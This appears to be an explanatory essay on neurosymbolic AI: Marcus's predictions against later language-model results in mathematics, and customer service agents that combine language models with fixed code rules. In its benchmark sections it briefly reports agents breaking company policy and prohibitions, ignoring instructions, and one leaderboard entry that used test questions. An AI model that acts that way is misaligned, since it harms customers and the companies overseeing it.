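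The formula includes the tax but not the model's size or ability, so a constant tax of 10 delays the interpretable version by 2.2 years whether the original model is small or very large. If the tax rises tenfold as models grow, the delay lengthens by another 2.2 years. It therefore matters a lot whether Steerling's offset is really fixed, because a small tax that keeps growing can eventually cause a longer delay than a large constant one.

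The delay is constant only if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate and interpretable designs share in the gains. Weight-sparse models may not share in them, because chip designers keep optimising for dense blocks of numbers. The rate is also based on models up to 2023 and could have changed since.

A developer of interpretable models could shorten the lag by spending more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If the developer could match that growth as well as the gains in efficiency, g would be about 12.7, and needing ten times the computation for the same performance would put its models only 11 months behind the leaders. But someone would have to pay for a frontier-sized training run to get performance the leaders had reached about a year earlier.

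Even a constant delay can decide a competition, because customers compare the models available today. An interpretable model has to compete with current ordinary models, not the two-year-old ones it matches. If most customers choose the stronger model, its developer earns more and can afford a larger training run. A developer of interpretable models with a tenfold tax and a tenth of its rival's budget has, in effect, a hundredfold handicap, and by the same formula its delay doubles from 2.2 years to 4.4.

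The delay matters much less when the performance of older models is good enough for the task. A bank that only needs to sort customers' letters by topic might gain little from a newer model but a lot from seeing which concepts affected each decision. It would then care more about running costs, which differ greatly between the designs. A weight-sparse model costs at least 100 times as much to run as an ordinary one of similar ability, so the bank would pay extra for every letter it sorted. Steerling's concept layer adds only about 4% to the model's parameters.

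## Did language and reasoning turn out to need symbols?

Weight-sparse models and concept layers change a neural network so that people can read more of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted to change networks mainly because he thought they could not reason. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) included opacity among ten weaknesses of the technique, but thought it unclear how much it would matter in the long run. He argued that the field would have to combine networks with symbolic systems. He was predicting that opaque systems would fail, so the performance of later models can count against his view.

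### Why a network could not copy an odd number

Marcus's argument depends on the claim that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly. A system interpolates when a new case falls among the examples it trained on, and extrapolates when the case falls outside them.

His clearest evidence came from 1997, when he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and every training example was even. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they had never seen, but when given 15 (1111), they returned 14 (1110).

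The usual training rule explains the mistake. After each example, it changes a weight by this amount:

change = learning rate × error signal × value of the input

Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was 0 in every example and the weights leading from it never changed. The last output unit learned to produce 0 every time. A person sees that all the digits get the same treatment, but the network had separate weights for each digit, and nothing it learned about the other digits carried over to the last one. Adding layers and units didn't help.

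A computer program can return any number it is given, including one nobody has tried, with the single instruction "return x". When the program runs, it binds the variable x to a particular number. Marcus thought people rely on something similar when they apply a word like "sister" to a family they have just met.

Marcus saw the same weakness in the language systems of the time. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages, and found that adding an irrelevant sentence to the passages cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Marcus also said that common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, were essentially outside the scope of deep learning.

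The 1997 result is sound but applies to only one network design. A transformer, the network behind today's language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it can use what it learns about a word in one position when the word appears in another. Its attention heads can also copy information between positions, as in the circuit that OpenAI's researchers traced for closing quotation marks. These features don't guarantee extrapolation, but they remove the obstacle that stopped the 1997 networks.

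### Four steps to robust AI

Two years later, Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, turned the diagnosis into a proposal. He wanted "robust" AI, which would apply what it knows as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. He thought this would take four things:

- **A hybrid architecture** would join a network that learns to a symbolic part that performs operations over variables.
- **A large store of knowledge** would include abstract and causal facts, such as that liquid escapes from a broken bottle. Developers would build in some basic knowledge of time, space and causality from the start.
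- **Reasoning mechanisms** would draw new conclusions from that knowledge.
- **Cognitive models** would keep a running record of people and objects. If someone leaves clothes at the dry cleaner's, the record places them there until someone collects them.

Marcus wrote that AI systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", the language model OpenAI had released in 2019. He rejected Sutton's bitter lesson because its examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition. He expected sheer computing power to give patchy results in conversation, which is open-ended.

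Proponents of deep learning were just as confident. According to Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed Marcus's 2018 defence of hybrids as "mostly wrong". In November 2020 another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, said, "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything."

### Cyc and the sixteen requirements

In 2023 Marcus joined Doug Lenat, who had launched the symbolic system Cyc in 1984, to describe what the new chatbots still lacked. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. First comes explanation, which means the system can answer "why?" again and again until it reaches facts with a known source. Several others are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation, and weighing arguments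 for and against. The system should also cope with:

- the difference between "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother"
- nested hopes and beliefs
- statements that hold only in some contexts
- conclusions that new information overturns

The remaining abilities are understanding other minds, knowing one's own limits, following explicit ethical principles, working fast enough, having enough language and perception for the job, and knowing a great deal. Lenat and Marcus did not say what would count as passing for any of the 16, so it is hard to say how many a given model has.

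Cyc was their example of a system built the opposite way from a language model. Its staff spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of statements in a formal logic, such as that animals have heads and that two objects don't share a physical part. If someone asks whether a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, Cyc can infer that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. Each rule is true only by default, so together they make a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc can print every step and the source of every rule.

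Logic expressive enough for this is very slow. To compensate, Cyc uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that only solves quadratic equations. A general theorem prover served as a last resort, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team eventually switched it off.

Lenat and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with a formal reasoner such as Cyc, and they described five ways to do it. Cyc could reject the model's false statements, generate true statements for it to train on, draw further conclusions from its output, or supply an auditable explanation. The language model could also translate English into Cyc's logic, which would save Cyc's staff years of writing.

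The last step, translating language into logic, was the weak point. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its formula represented the date, rather than the person, as touching the object. Three years earlier, Marcus had praised Cyc's reasoning about *Romeo and Juliet* but noted that people had translated the plot into logic by hand.

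### What happened to the published failures

Marcus illustrated his case with GPT-2's mistakes. The model output "at my mom's house" when asked where some clothes were after their owner had dropped them off at the dry cleaner's. It gave a total of seventeen for a prompt in which two of six frogs left a log and three more joined. Google's Meena, a chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text, gave the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. Marcus concluded that more data alone would probably not solve the problem.

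At first, a larger model did no better on the dry-cleaning question. In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis tried it on GPT-3 and got the answer "I have a lot of clothes." In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in a post about a public bet on such questions, tried the prompts that Marcus had published as failures on a later version of GPT-3, which got most of them right. OpenAI had by then fine-tuned the model with human feedback, so scale was not the only change, but it had not added a symbolic record of where the clothes were.

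A published example of a model failing stops being a good test once developers can train on it. In 2018 Marcus proposed an eighth-grade science exam as one of his broader challenges, and in 2020 he cited the success of Aristo, a complex hybrid system, on such exams. In March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 96.3% on the ARC Challenge for GPT-4, a language model with no separate reasoner. The ARC Challenge is a set of grade-school science questions that the Allen Institute for AI chose because simple retrieval methods got them wrong.

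Marcus then relied more on altered riddles. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), he described ChatGPT's responses to changed versions of familiar puzzles. When given a changed version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, it gave an answer modelled on the original that made no sense in the new version. Marcus wrote that people could always find a variation that a given system would get wrong. That may be true, but it would also be true of a system that failed once in a million tries, so it is more useful to measure how often models fail.

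### From silver with symbols to gold in prose

Mathematics is a better test than riddles. Competition problems are new, solutions take many steps, and a proof is either right or wrong.

In July 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

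AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine works out what follows from the given facts but gets stuck. The language model then suggests adding a point D halfway along BC. The engine can now show that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

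AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A language model proposes steps, Lean rejects any that don't follow, and a search program explores the rest. In training, the model learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. LeCun had argued that logical reasoning is incompatible with gradient-based learning, because logic uses discrete steps and gradients need smooth changes. AlphaProof avoided this problem because the model could learn from Lean's verdict of right or wrong, without gradients having to pass through the logic.

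Marcus welcomed both systems as hybrids and wrote, "There can be no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the breadth of human ability.) He also pointed out a serious shortcoming, that people had translated the problems into formal language by hand.

In July 2025, experimental general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language. They finished within the contest's four and a half hours, while the 2024 systems had needed up to three days for some problems.

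If reasoning at this level required a symbolic engine, models without one should have done worse. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different, the models were a year newer, and neither company fully described its training, which could have included formal checkers. But during the contest, the models reasoned in text without a deduction engine, and Marcus's argument implied that this would not work.

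AI systems then produced results in research mathematics. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", after learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes further results by November, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

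### What a proof checker does

A proof in Lean is a piece of code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first states formally that if a = 2m and b = 2n, there is a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The proof sets k = m + n and shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from Lean's rules and from results it has already accepted. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

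Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way wherever the idea came from. When a model writes a proof in prose and someone later translates it into Lean, the check makes people more certain of the result but plays no part in the model's reasoning. In AlphaProof, by contrast, Lean guided the search and provided the training signal, so the system could not have worked without it.

External checking still supports part of Marcus's case. He argued that language models have no inherent way to verify their own output, and mathematicians who want a proof in Lean are refusing to rely on that output unchecked. Lenat and Marcus listed this arrangement, in which a formal system checks what a language model produces, first among their five proposals. Lean even resembles Cyc in having a large library that people formalised by hand, though the library covers mathematics rather than common sense.

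Proof checking also lets a mathematician accept a proof from a model whose workings nobody can follow, as long as they have read the formal statement and trust the kernel. The statement still has to be written carefully. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless formal statement can be true while the intended claim is false.

The method is much harder to apply to a bank, because software can check whether a refusal followed a rule but not whether the rule is good.

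### Does using a tool make a system a hybrid?

As language models succeeded at tasks he had expected to need symbols, Marcus increasingly argued that the successful systems were hybrids. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025) applied this argument to models from OpenAI and xAI that can write a program, run it and use the result. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) made a similar argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line pattern-matching component, which Marcus described as straight out of classical symbolic AI.

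This argument would make almost any AI system neurosymbolic. Marcus himself observed in 2020 that operations over variables underlie all web browsers and operating systems, as well as the software that runs virtually every neural network. If ordinary code around a network makes a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too and can't be the standard example of what goes wrong without symbols.

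A more informative test is to ask what a system would lose without its symbolic part. Marcus applied this test to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, noting that its networks played worse without the search.

| System | Symbolic part | What would be left without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Deduction engine | Suggestions for extra points and lines, but no proof |
| AlphaProof | Lean and a search program | Proposed steps that nothing has checked |
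| Gold-level models of 2025 | None during the contest | The same result |
| Grok 4 with tools | Code execution, alongside web search | About two-thirds of its score on a hard exam |
| Prose proofs later checked in Lean | Lean's kernel | The same proof, with less certainty that it is right |
| Claude Code | The program that runs the agent | A model that can write code but can't edit files or run tests by itself |

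The Grok 4 figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions. Scientific American reported a score of 25.4% for the model alone and 38.6% with tools. The tools included web search, so not all the gain came from running code.

In June 2025, Apple researchers found that reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with small stacks of discs but broke down on larger ones. The player must move the stack from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the result as evidence that such models still "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably".

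Yet a model can write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. To move n discs, the program moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and puts the others back on top. A computer can then carry out all 1,023 moves for ten discs correctly. Marcus is right that the computer's symbolic machinery makes the execution reliable. But the model wrote the general rule, including its variables, and Marcus had said that networks couldn't represent such rules.

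Sutton could cite the same example in support of his view. Scientific American reported that he still thinks "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects to building in what people know about a problem, and a program that runs Python code has no knowledge of pegs and discs built into it.

In 2020, Marcus had proposed the stricter test of looking inside a successful network for parts that correspond to variables, bindings and operations. Finding them would vindicate both networks and symbols, while finding none would be a defeat for symbols. His "strong bet" was that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables.

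There is some evidence for that bet. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt told models where two people lived and then asked about one of them. They found that the models marked each person and the matching place with related patterns of activation. When the researchers swapped the patterns, the models mixed up who lived where. This looks like variable binding, but the networks learned it in training rather than having it built in. Evidence against the bet is harder to get, because a failed search for variables may only mean that researchers have not found them yet.

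Marcus's reply therefore successfully defends the prediction that many of the best systems would combine networks with symbolic tools. Many customer-service agents do so too. Belle and Marcus also have good reason, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, to reject the idea that scaling is all you need. But the reply abandons most of the 2020 blueprint, which treated hand-built frameworks for time and space, explicit reasoning mechanisms and cognitive models as prerequisites. The prediction that networks would fail without them was wrong for Olympiad mathematics and school science. Hinton's claim that deep learning will do everything has not been borne out either, since developers keep giving their models tools.

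Giving a model a tool also doesn't make the whole system readable. If a model writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, anyone can inspect the program, but not how the network came to write it.

### Right once and right every time

Marcus asked for reliability as well as ability, and models that can do research mathematics still make elementary mistakes. To measure how often, Kelly and colleagues created Humanity's First Exam and gave 18 models its 544 questions, which are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. The exam therefore quantifies Marcus's point about altered riddles.

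The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got at least one right answer in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%.

Small error rates compound quickly over several steps. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time and complete a 20-step job without error 54% of the time. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on an ordinary benchmark and still be unfit to process loans without supervision.

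These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once. They also chose questions on which failure would seem shocking. The gap between success on one try and consistent success is better evidence, because it compares each model with itself. It shows that the best models can answer these questions but don't always do so.

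Marcus's doubts about reliability have held up better than his doubts about reasoning, but that doesn't mean symbols would fix the problem. In 2018 he proposed that networks handle perception, where they excelled, and that symbolic systems handle inference. On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Marcus had warned that vision systems were easy to fool, but his plan still relied on them to supply facts to the symbolic part.

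*HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception, supports the same conclusion. Models averaged 16% on its counting questions, even with three tries at each, and 62% of the questions were not solved by any model. The models tested included GPT-6 Astra, which can solve competition mathematics problems without writing anything down. A hybrid lending system would still depend on its neural network to count the missed payments correctly.

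## Customer service and task dialogue

Customer service is a more everyday test of whether neural networks need symbols than Olympiad mathematics is. An airline wants its chatbot to handle whatever customers type and to apply the refund policy the same way every time. Until about 2018, companies usually tried to achieve both with a pipeline of separate modules that engineers could inspect. Language models now handle most of the conversation, but ordinary code still issues the refunds.

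### One flight booking, module by module

Suppose a customer types, "I need to get to Denver on Friday morning." In a typical pipeline, four modules handle the message in turn:

1. Language understanding classifies the message as a flight booking and fills slots, the named blanks on an invisible form: destination = Denver, date = Friday, time = morning.
2. A state tracker adds these values to its record of the conversation, where the slot for the departure city is still empty.
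3. A policy picks the next action. One of its rules is to ask for any required slot that is empty, so it picks "ask for departure city".
4. A template turns the action into words: "Where are you flying from?"

The customer answers, "Boston, but make it Saturday." The tracker fills the empty slot with Boston and changes the date to Saturday. All required slots are now filled, so the policy searches for flights, and the system reports the result using another template.

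Builders had good reasons to trust this design. Each module logs its output, so if the airline's system books a flight to the wrong city, an engineer can find out whether the first module misread the message or the tracker lost the answer. The engineer can then correct that module and add the conversation to a set of tests. Builders can also rule out some mistakes altogether. *Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) gives the example of a bank, whose system must make customers log in before it retrieves any account information.

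Customers' speech didn't fit neatly into forms. The Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) pointed out in *Google Duplex* that "OK for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people in a phone call about a reservation. The sentence that settles which is meant may have come much earlier, and if the first module misreads the phrase, every later module works from that error. A change of topic is worse, because when the customer asks whether a dog could travel on "that one", the form has no slot for dogs and no record of which flight "that one" is.

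Engineers could add a slot, some rules and a template for dogs, but they had to do the same for every other topic. They also had to label separate training data for each module that learned from examples. Williams and colleagues noted that it was often unclear what the tracker's record should contain, even though the policy relied only on that record.

They also measured how well a commercial system of this kind worked, Microsoft's customer support program, which sent people to one of several hundred topics, each with rules written by support professionals. The rules got the whole conversation right 64.9% of the time for forgotten passwords and 42.1% for blocked accounts, even though these conversations averaged only about two replies from the system. The judges were building a competing system, but when several replies seemed equally good, they counted the existing system's reply as correct.

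### Google Duplex and the phrase book

On 8 May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a program that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make appointments. It sounded human and even said "um". At its core was a neural network trained on recorded phone calls rather than a set of scripts, but Google's Leviathan and Matias said that it worked only in "closed domains" narrow enough to explore extensively. Experienced operators supervised its training in each new domain, and when it could not complete a call, it handed the call to a person.

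Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that month in a New York Times essay, which Gulf News reprinted as *Artificial intelligence not even close to humanlike thought*. They argued that Google had kept Duplex narrow because the field had no idea how to do better. People can combine a modest number of words and rules into endlessly many sentences, they reasoned, so no collection of recorded conversations will cover them all. They compared a program that has learned patterns from recordings to a tourist with a phrase book, who manages until someone says the restaurant is redecorating that week. They wrote that open-ended conversation was "nowhere in sight" and proposed returning to knowledge engineering, which means writing down the basic elements of human understanding as a system of rules.

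This was a fair description of 2018. In a demonstration that summer, a reporter playing a restaurant employee told Duplex that the requested date was full and offered the next day. Duplex could not handle the reply and transferred the call to a human operator, according to The Mercury News' *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations* (2018). Google's Scott Huffman said the company was "very, very, very far" from a program that could hold a general conversation. A year later, The New York Times still described the service as "part-machine, part-human" in *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (copy at News Sniffer).

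Marcus and Davis also predicted that more data and more learned patterns would not solve the problem. Their premise that there are endlessly many possible sentences is true, but the prediction follows only if a network can't respond sensibly to anything beyond close variations on its training data.

### Two designs that kept some structure

Other researchers wanted to keep the neural network and add code around it. In a Hybrid Code Network, a recurrent neural network reads the conversation and assigns a probability to each action the system could take. A developer's code supplies an action mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which actions are currently allowed. The program multiplies each probability by its one or zero, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

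Suppose a bank customer who has not logged in asks for a balance. The network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "show balance", 0.3 to "ask for log-in" and 0.1 to "ask customer to repeat". The mask (0, 1, 1) sets the first probability to zero, however high it was. Rescaling the other two gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the program asks the customer to log in.

Williams and colleagues compared the design with hand-written rules and with end-to-end models, which are networks that learned everything from transcripts. The task was to recommend restaurants in two sets of conversations, one synthetic and one from people talking to real dialogue systems. The figures are the share of replies that exactly matched the recorded reply.

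| System | Synthetic conversations | Conversations with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 100% | 33.3% |
| Best end-to-end network | 96.0% | 51.1% |
| Hybrid, without the mask | 100% | 55.6% |
| Hybrid, with the mask | 100% | 52.7% |

The rules were perfect on conversations generated by other rules, but got two replies in three wrong in conversations with people. The hybrid did best, using about 250 lines of Python. It equalled earlier networks after training on 200 conversations instead of 1,618. No system got every reply right in even 2% of the human conversations, though exact matching is a harsh measure because a different reply might have served the customer just as well. The mask did not improve accuracy with people, but this score doesn't measure its benefit, which is the guarantee about log-ins.

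The same researchers tried a Hybrid Code Network on Microsoft's password and account problems, where it overtook the rules professionals had written after about 30 training conversations. The researchers could find no useful constraints to program for this task, so they wrote no special code. The network alone beat the rules, choosing among the replies that the rule-based system already used.

Andreas, Bufe and colleagues at Microsoft's Semantic Machines group wrote in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020) that slot-filling systems were easy to train but hard to extend, and that networks given no set format for recording a conversation failed to learn a suitable one. They proposed a richer structure, in which a network translates each request into a short program whose steps join a growing graph of everything the conversation has mentioned or calculated.

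In the flight booking example, "When does the first flight to Denver on Friday leave?" would become a program that finds the flight and then looks up its departure time. If the customer adds "What about Saturday?", the network only has to write a *revise* command, which finds the most recent calculation that used a date and copies it with Saturday in place of Friday. The answer is again a departure time, although the customer didn't mention one. "That one" becomes a *refer* command, which searches the graph for a suitable flight. An impossible request produces an error message, and the customer can then correct the request. Someone who asks about 30 February and then says "I meant March" gets an answer for 30 March.

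Annotators added such programs by hand to about 41,500 conversations. The network predicted the right program for 66.5% of test requests, compared with 60.6% when the researchers removed the two commands and made it spell out each calculation. On MultiWOZ, a public set of conversations about bookings, it recorded the customer's wishes correctly throughout 22.0% of conversations, compared with 16.8% for TRADE, a network designed for that job. So explicit structure helped the networks of 2020. Andreas and colleagues thought keeping track of so many connections across a long conversation "remains a challenge even for modern attentional architectures", the family that includes transformers.

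### Meena and a bigger network

In January 2020, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google asked in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* whether a conversational system needed other components or only a bigger network. They trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena had no slots, tracker or list of topics.

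Paid judges marked each reply as sensible or not and, if sensible, as specific to the conversation or not. The score is the average of the two percentages. Judges rated specificity because a trivial program that only replied "I don't know" or "ok" seemed sensible 70% of the time. Its replies were never specific, so it scored 35%. People scored 86%. Meena scored 72%, or 79% with a filter on its replies and better-tuned settings. The higher score was 23 points above the existing chatbots the team tested, including Mitsuku and XiaoIce, which relied on hand-built frameworks.

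Versions of Meena that predicted text better also held better conversations, and the relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.93). Adiwardana and colleagues inferred that better prediction alone might be enough to reach a human-level score. Their forecast was similar in spirit to the scaling laws that OpenAI published the same month, and contrary to Marcus and Davis's forecast.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could discuss almost any subject, follow a change of topic and work out what "that one" meant, without a graph or a hand-written store of common sense. The forecast that open conversation would need knowledge engineering had failed in four and a half years. But Meena's judges had only rated whether each reply was sensible and specific, which didn't test whether a conversational network could be trusted with an airline's refund policy.

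### Eight attempts at the same refund

Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, built a test for them called *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). These agents are language models that can call functions in other software, for example to look up an order or cancel a flight. The test gives each agent a written company policy and a database, and another language model plays the customer. There are 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. In one airline task, a passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. An agent passes a task if it leaves the database exactly as it should be and includes the required facts in its messages.

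Because a company needs the same request to get the same treatment every time, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded c times in n trials, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a 54% chance of succeeding twice in a row, calculated as C(6, 2) / C(8, 2) = 15/28. The measure programmers commonly use, the chance of at least one success in two attempts, would be 96%. That measure suits work where a failed attempt can be discarded, such as a draft of code, but not actions that affect a customer immediately, such as cancelling a flight.

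GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of passing the same shop task on all eight attempts was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of passing every task on each attempt, that figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So GPT-4o handled some requests dependably and failed others some or all of the time, and a company that could identify the requests it handled dependably could have used it for those.

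An agent can pass the test while breaking the policy, for example by making a correct return without asking the customer to confirm it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers, so scores on the test may not carry over to people.

### Salesforce puts more of Agentforce under fixed rules

Agentforce, a product from the customer-management software company Salesforce, lets companies build agents of this kind. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce's executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Parulekar blamed the models' randomness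 and their tendency to ignore particular instructions. Another problem was drift, in which an agent loses track of its job when a customer asks a distracting question. Scripted pipelines often had the opposite problem of failing to follow a change of topic.

A Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company was backtracking on language models and said it was being more intentional about where it used them. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had not lost trust in the models. He said it had always held that a language model alone was insufficient, and that it now wanted more control as customers moved from trials to real use. Models could become less consistent as a process grew longer, he said, and in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff,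 had put its agents' accuracy at about 93% the year before, which would mean about 70,000 failures in a million cases.

The two accounts differ mainly over what to call Salesforce's approach. In its Agent Script feature, the language model works out what a customer wants and conducts the conversation, while fixed logic carries out the critical steps. For example, when the recruitment firm Adecco screens job candidates, the model chats with them but must follow a set sequence. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) argued that adding fixed rules "isn't a step back for AI".

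Salesforce was selling the control it recommended, so neither the admission nor the denial is neutral evidence. Its earlier test results are more informative. In *Less Hallucinations, More Trust*, Salesforce reported that agents made the right function calls less than 65% of the time in CRMArena, its simulation of customer-management work. It claimed success on simpler requests, such as those at the tax firm 1-800Accountant, where it said Agentforce resolved 70% of chats in tax season without a person stepping in.

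By the end of 2025, more than 18,500 organisations were adopting or using Agentforce, which combines language models with rules. The Decoder reported that it was on track for over $500 million in annual sales.

### Who handles a refund now

Suppose the passenger to Denver writes, "My mum's in hospital and I can't go on Saturday. Can I get my money back?" The table compares how the old pipeline and an agent built on Salesforce's principle would handle the request.

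| Job | Pipeline of about 2018 | Agent with fixed rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the message | Classifier and slots | Language model |
| Keep track of the conversation | State tracker | Language model, rereading the text |
| Choose what to ask next | Hand-written policy | Language model, following written instructions |
| Check who the passenger is | Code | Code |
| Decide whether the fare is refundable | Code | Code, or the model applying a written policy |
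| Send the money | Code | Code |
| Write the reply | Template | Language model |

In customer service systems, language models now handle all the conversation, while code still does the jobs it already did well. People disagree about which of them should apply rules such as whether a fare is refundable, and τ-bench included both approaches. If an agent tried to charge a card that was not in the customer's profile, the database returned an error. But nothing stopped an agent from charging for the wrong number of bags. It had to read the baggage policy, which varied by membership level and cabin class, and fill in the number itself. Yao and colleagues compared this to the freedom that human agents have.

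This arrangement is a hybrid, and *Hybrid Code Networks* came closest to predicting it. In both its bank log-in check and the passenger identity check, code can block an action the network would otherwise choose. The dataflow design also anticipated part of it. Today's agents turn requests into function calls and respond to error messages, as that design did, but they don't need special commands for "that one" and "what about Saturday". Marcus and Davis's proposal fared worst, because the rules in Agentforce are a company's own procedures, and none of them encodes what a hospital is or why someone with a sick mother might not fly.

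Without the code, the model could still understand the passenger, discuss the fare and write a kind reply, but it could not safely send money. The rules limit the model's authority more than they make up for a lack of understanding. Companies limit their human staff in the same way, so a call-centre clerk may need a manager's approval for a large refund even when the clerk is able to reason about the case.

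Much of the old argument for the pipeline therefore still holds for actions, but not for conversation. The airline can log every function call and prove that no refund went out before an identity check. But if the model misunderstands which trip the passenger means, the code will refund the wrong trip even when it works as designed. An engineer cannot open the model and repair the faulty step. The usual remedy is to reword the instructions and rerun the tests several times, because the same conversation can succeed in one run and fail in another.

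### Whether better models need fewer rules

If the rules only make up for weak models, they should matter less as models improve, and there is some sign of this. According to Sierra, by early 2026 the best models routinely passed more than 80% of both the original τ-bench tasks and a later set about telecoms on the first attempt. They applied policies written in ordinary English far more often than GPT-4o had, without anyone turning the policies into code.

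Part of that rise may come from the test. Sierra corrected faulty tasks along the way, and Princeton's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included test questions. The telecoms set was also a harder kind of problem. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) made the customer act too, for instance by changing settings on a phone, and found that agents did significantly worse when they had to guide someone than when they could do everything themselves.

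Sierra's March 2026 test made the policies more realistic by scattering a bank's rules across many internal documents, so the agent has to find the relevant ones before it acts. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on its first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still about 40% when the researchers supplied the right documents. A later version of Sierra's post put the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies that the best first-attempt score had risen to roughly 37%.

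*CRM-Agent-Bench* (October 2026) ran models three times on 555 customer-management tasks, 165 of which included something the agent must not do. Every model did 8.8 to 20 percentage points worse on those 165. Those tasks may also have been harder in other ways, but the models complied with the prohibitions themselves in only 84.8% to 95.2% of checks. Code that blocks a forbidden refund costs very little to run, so a company would have reason to keep it even if a model broke the rule only once in 10,000 conversations.

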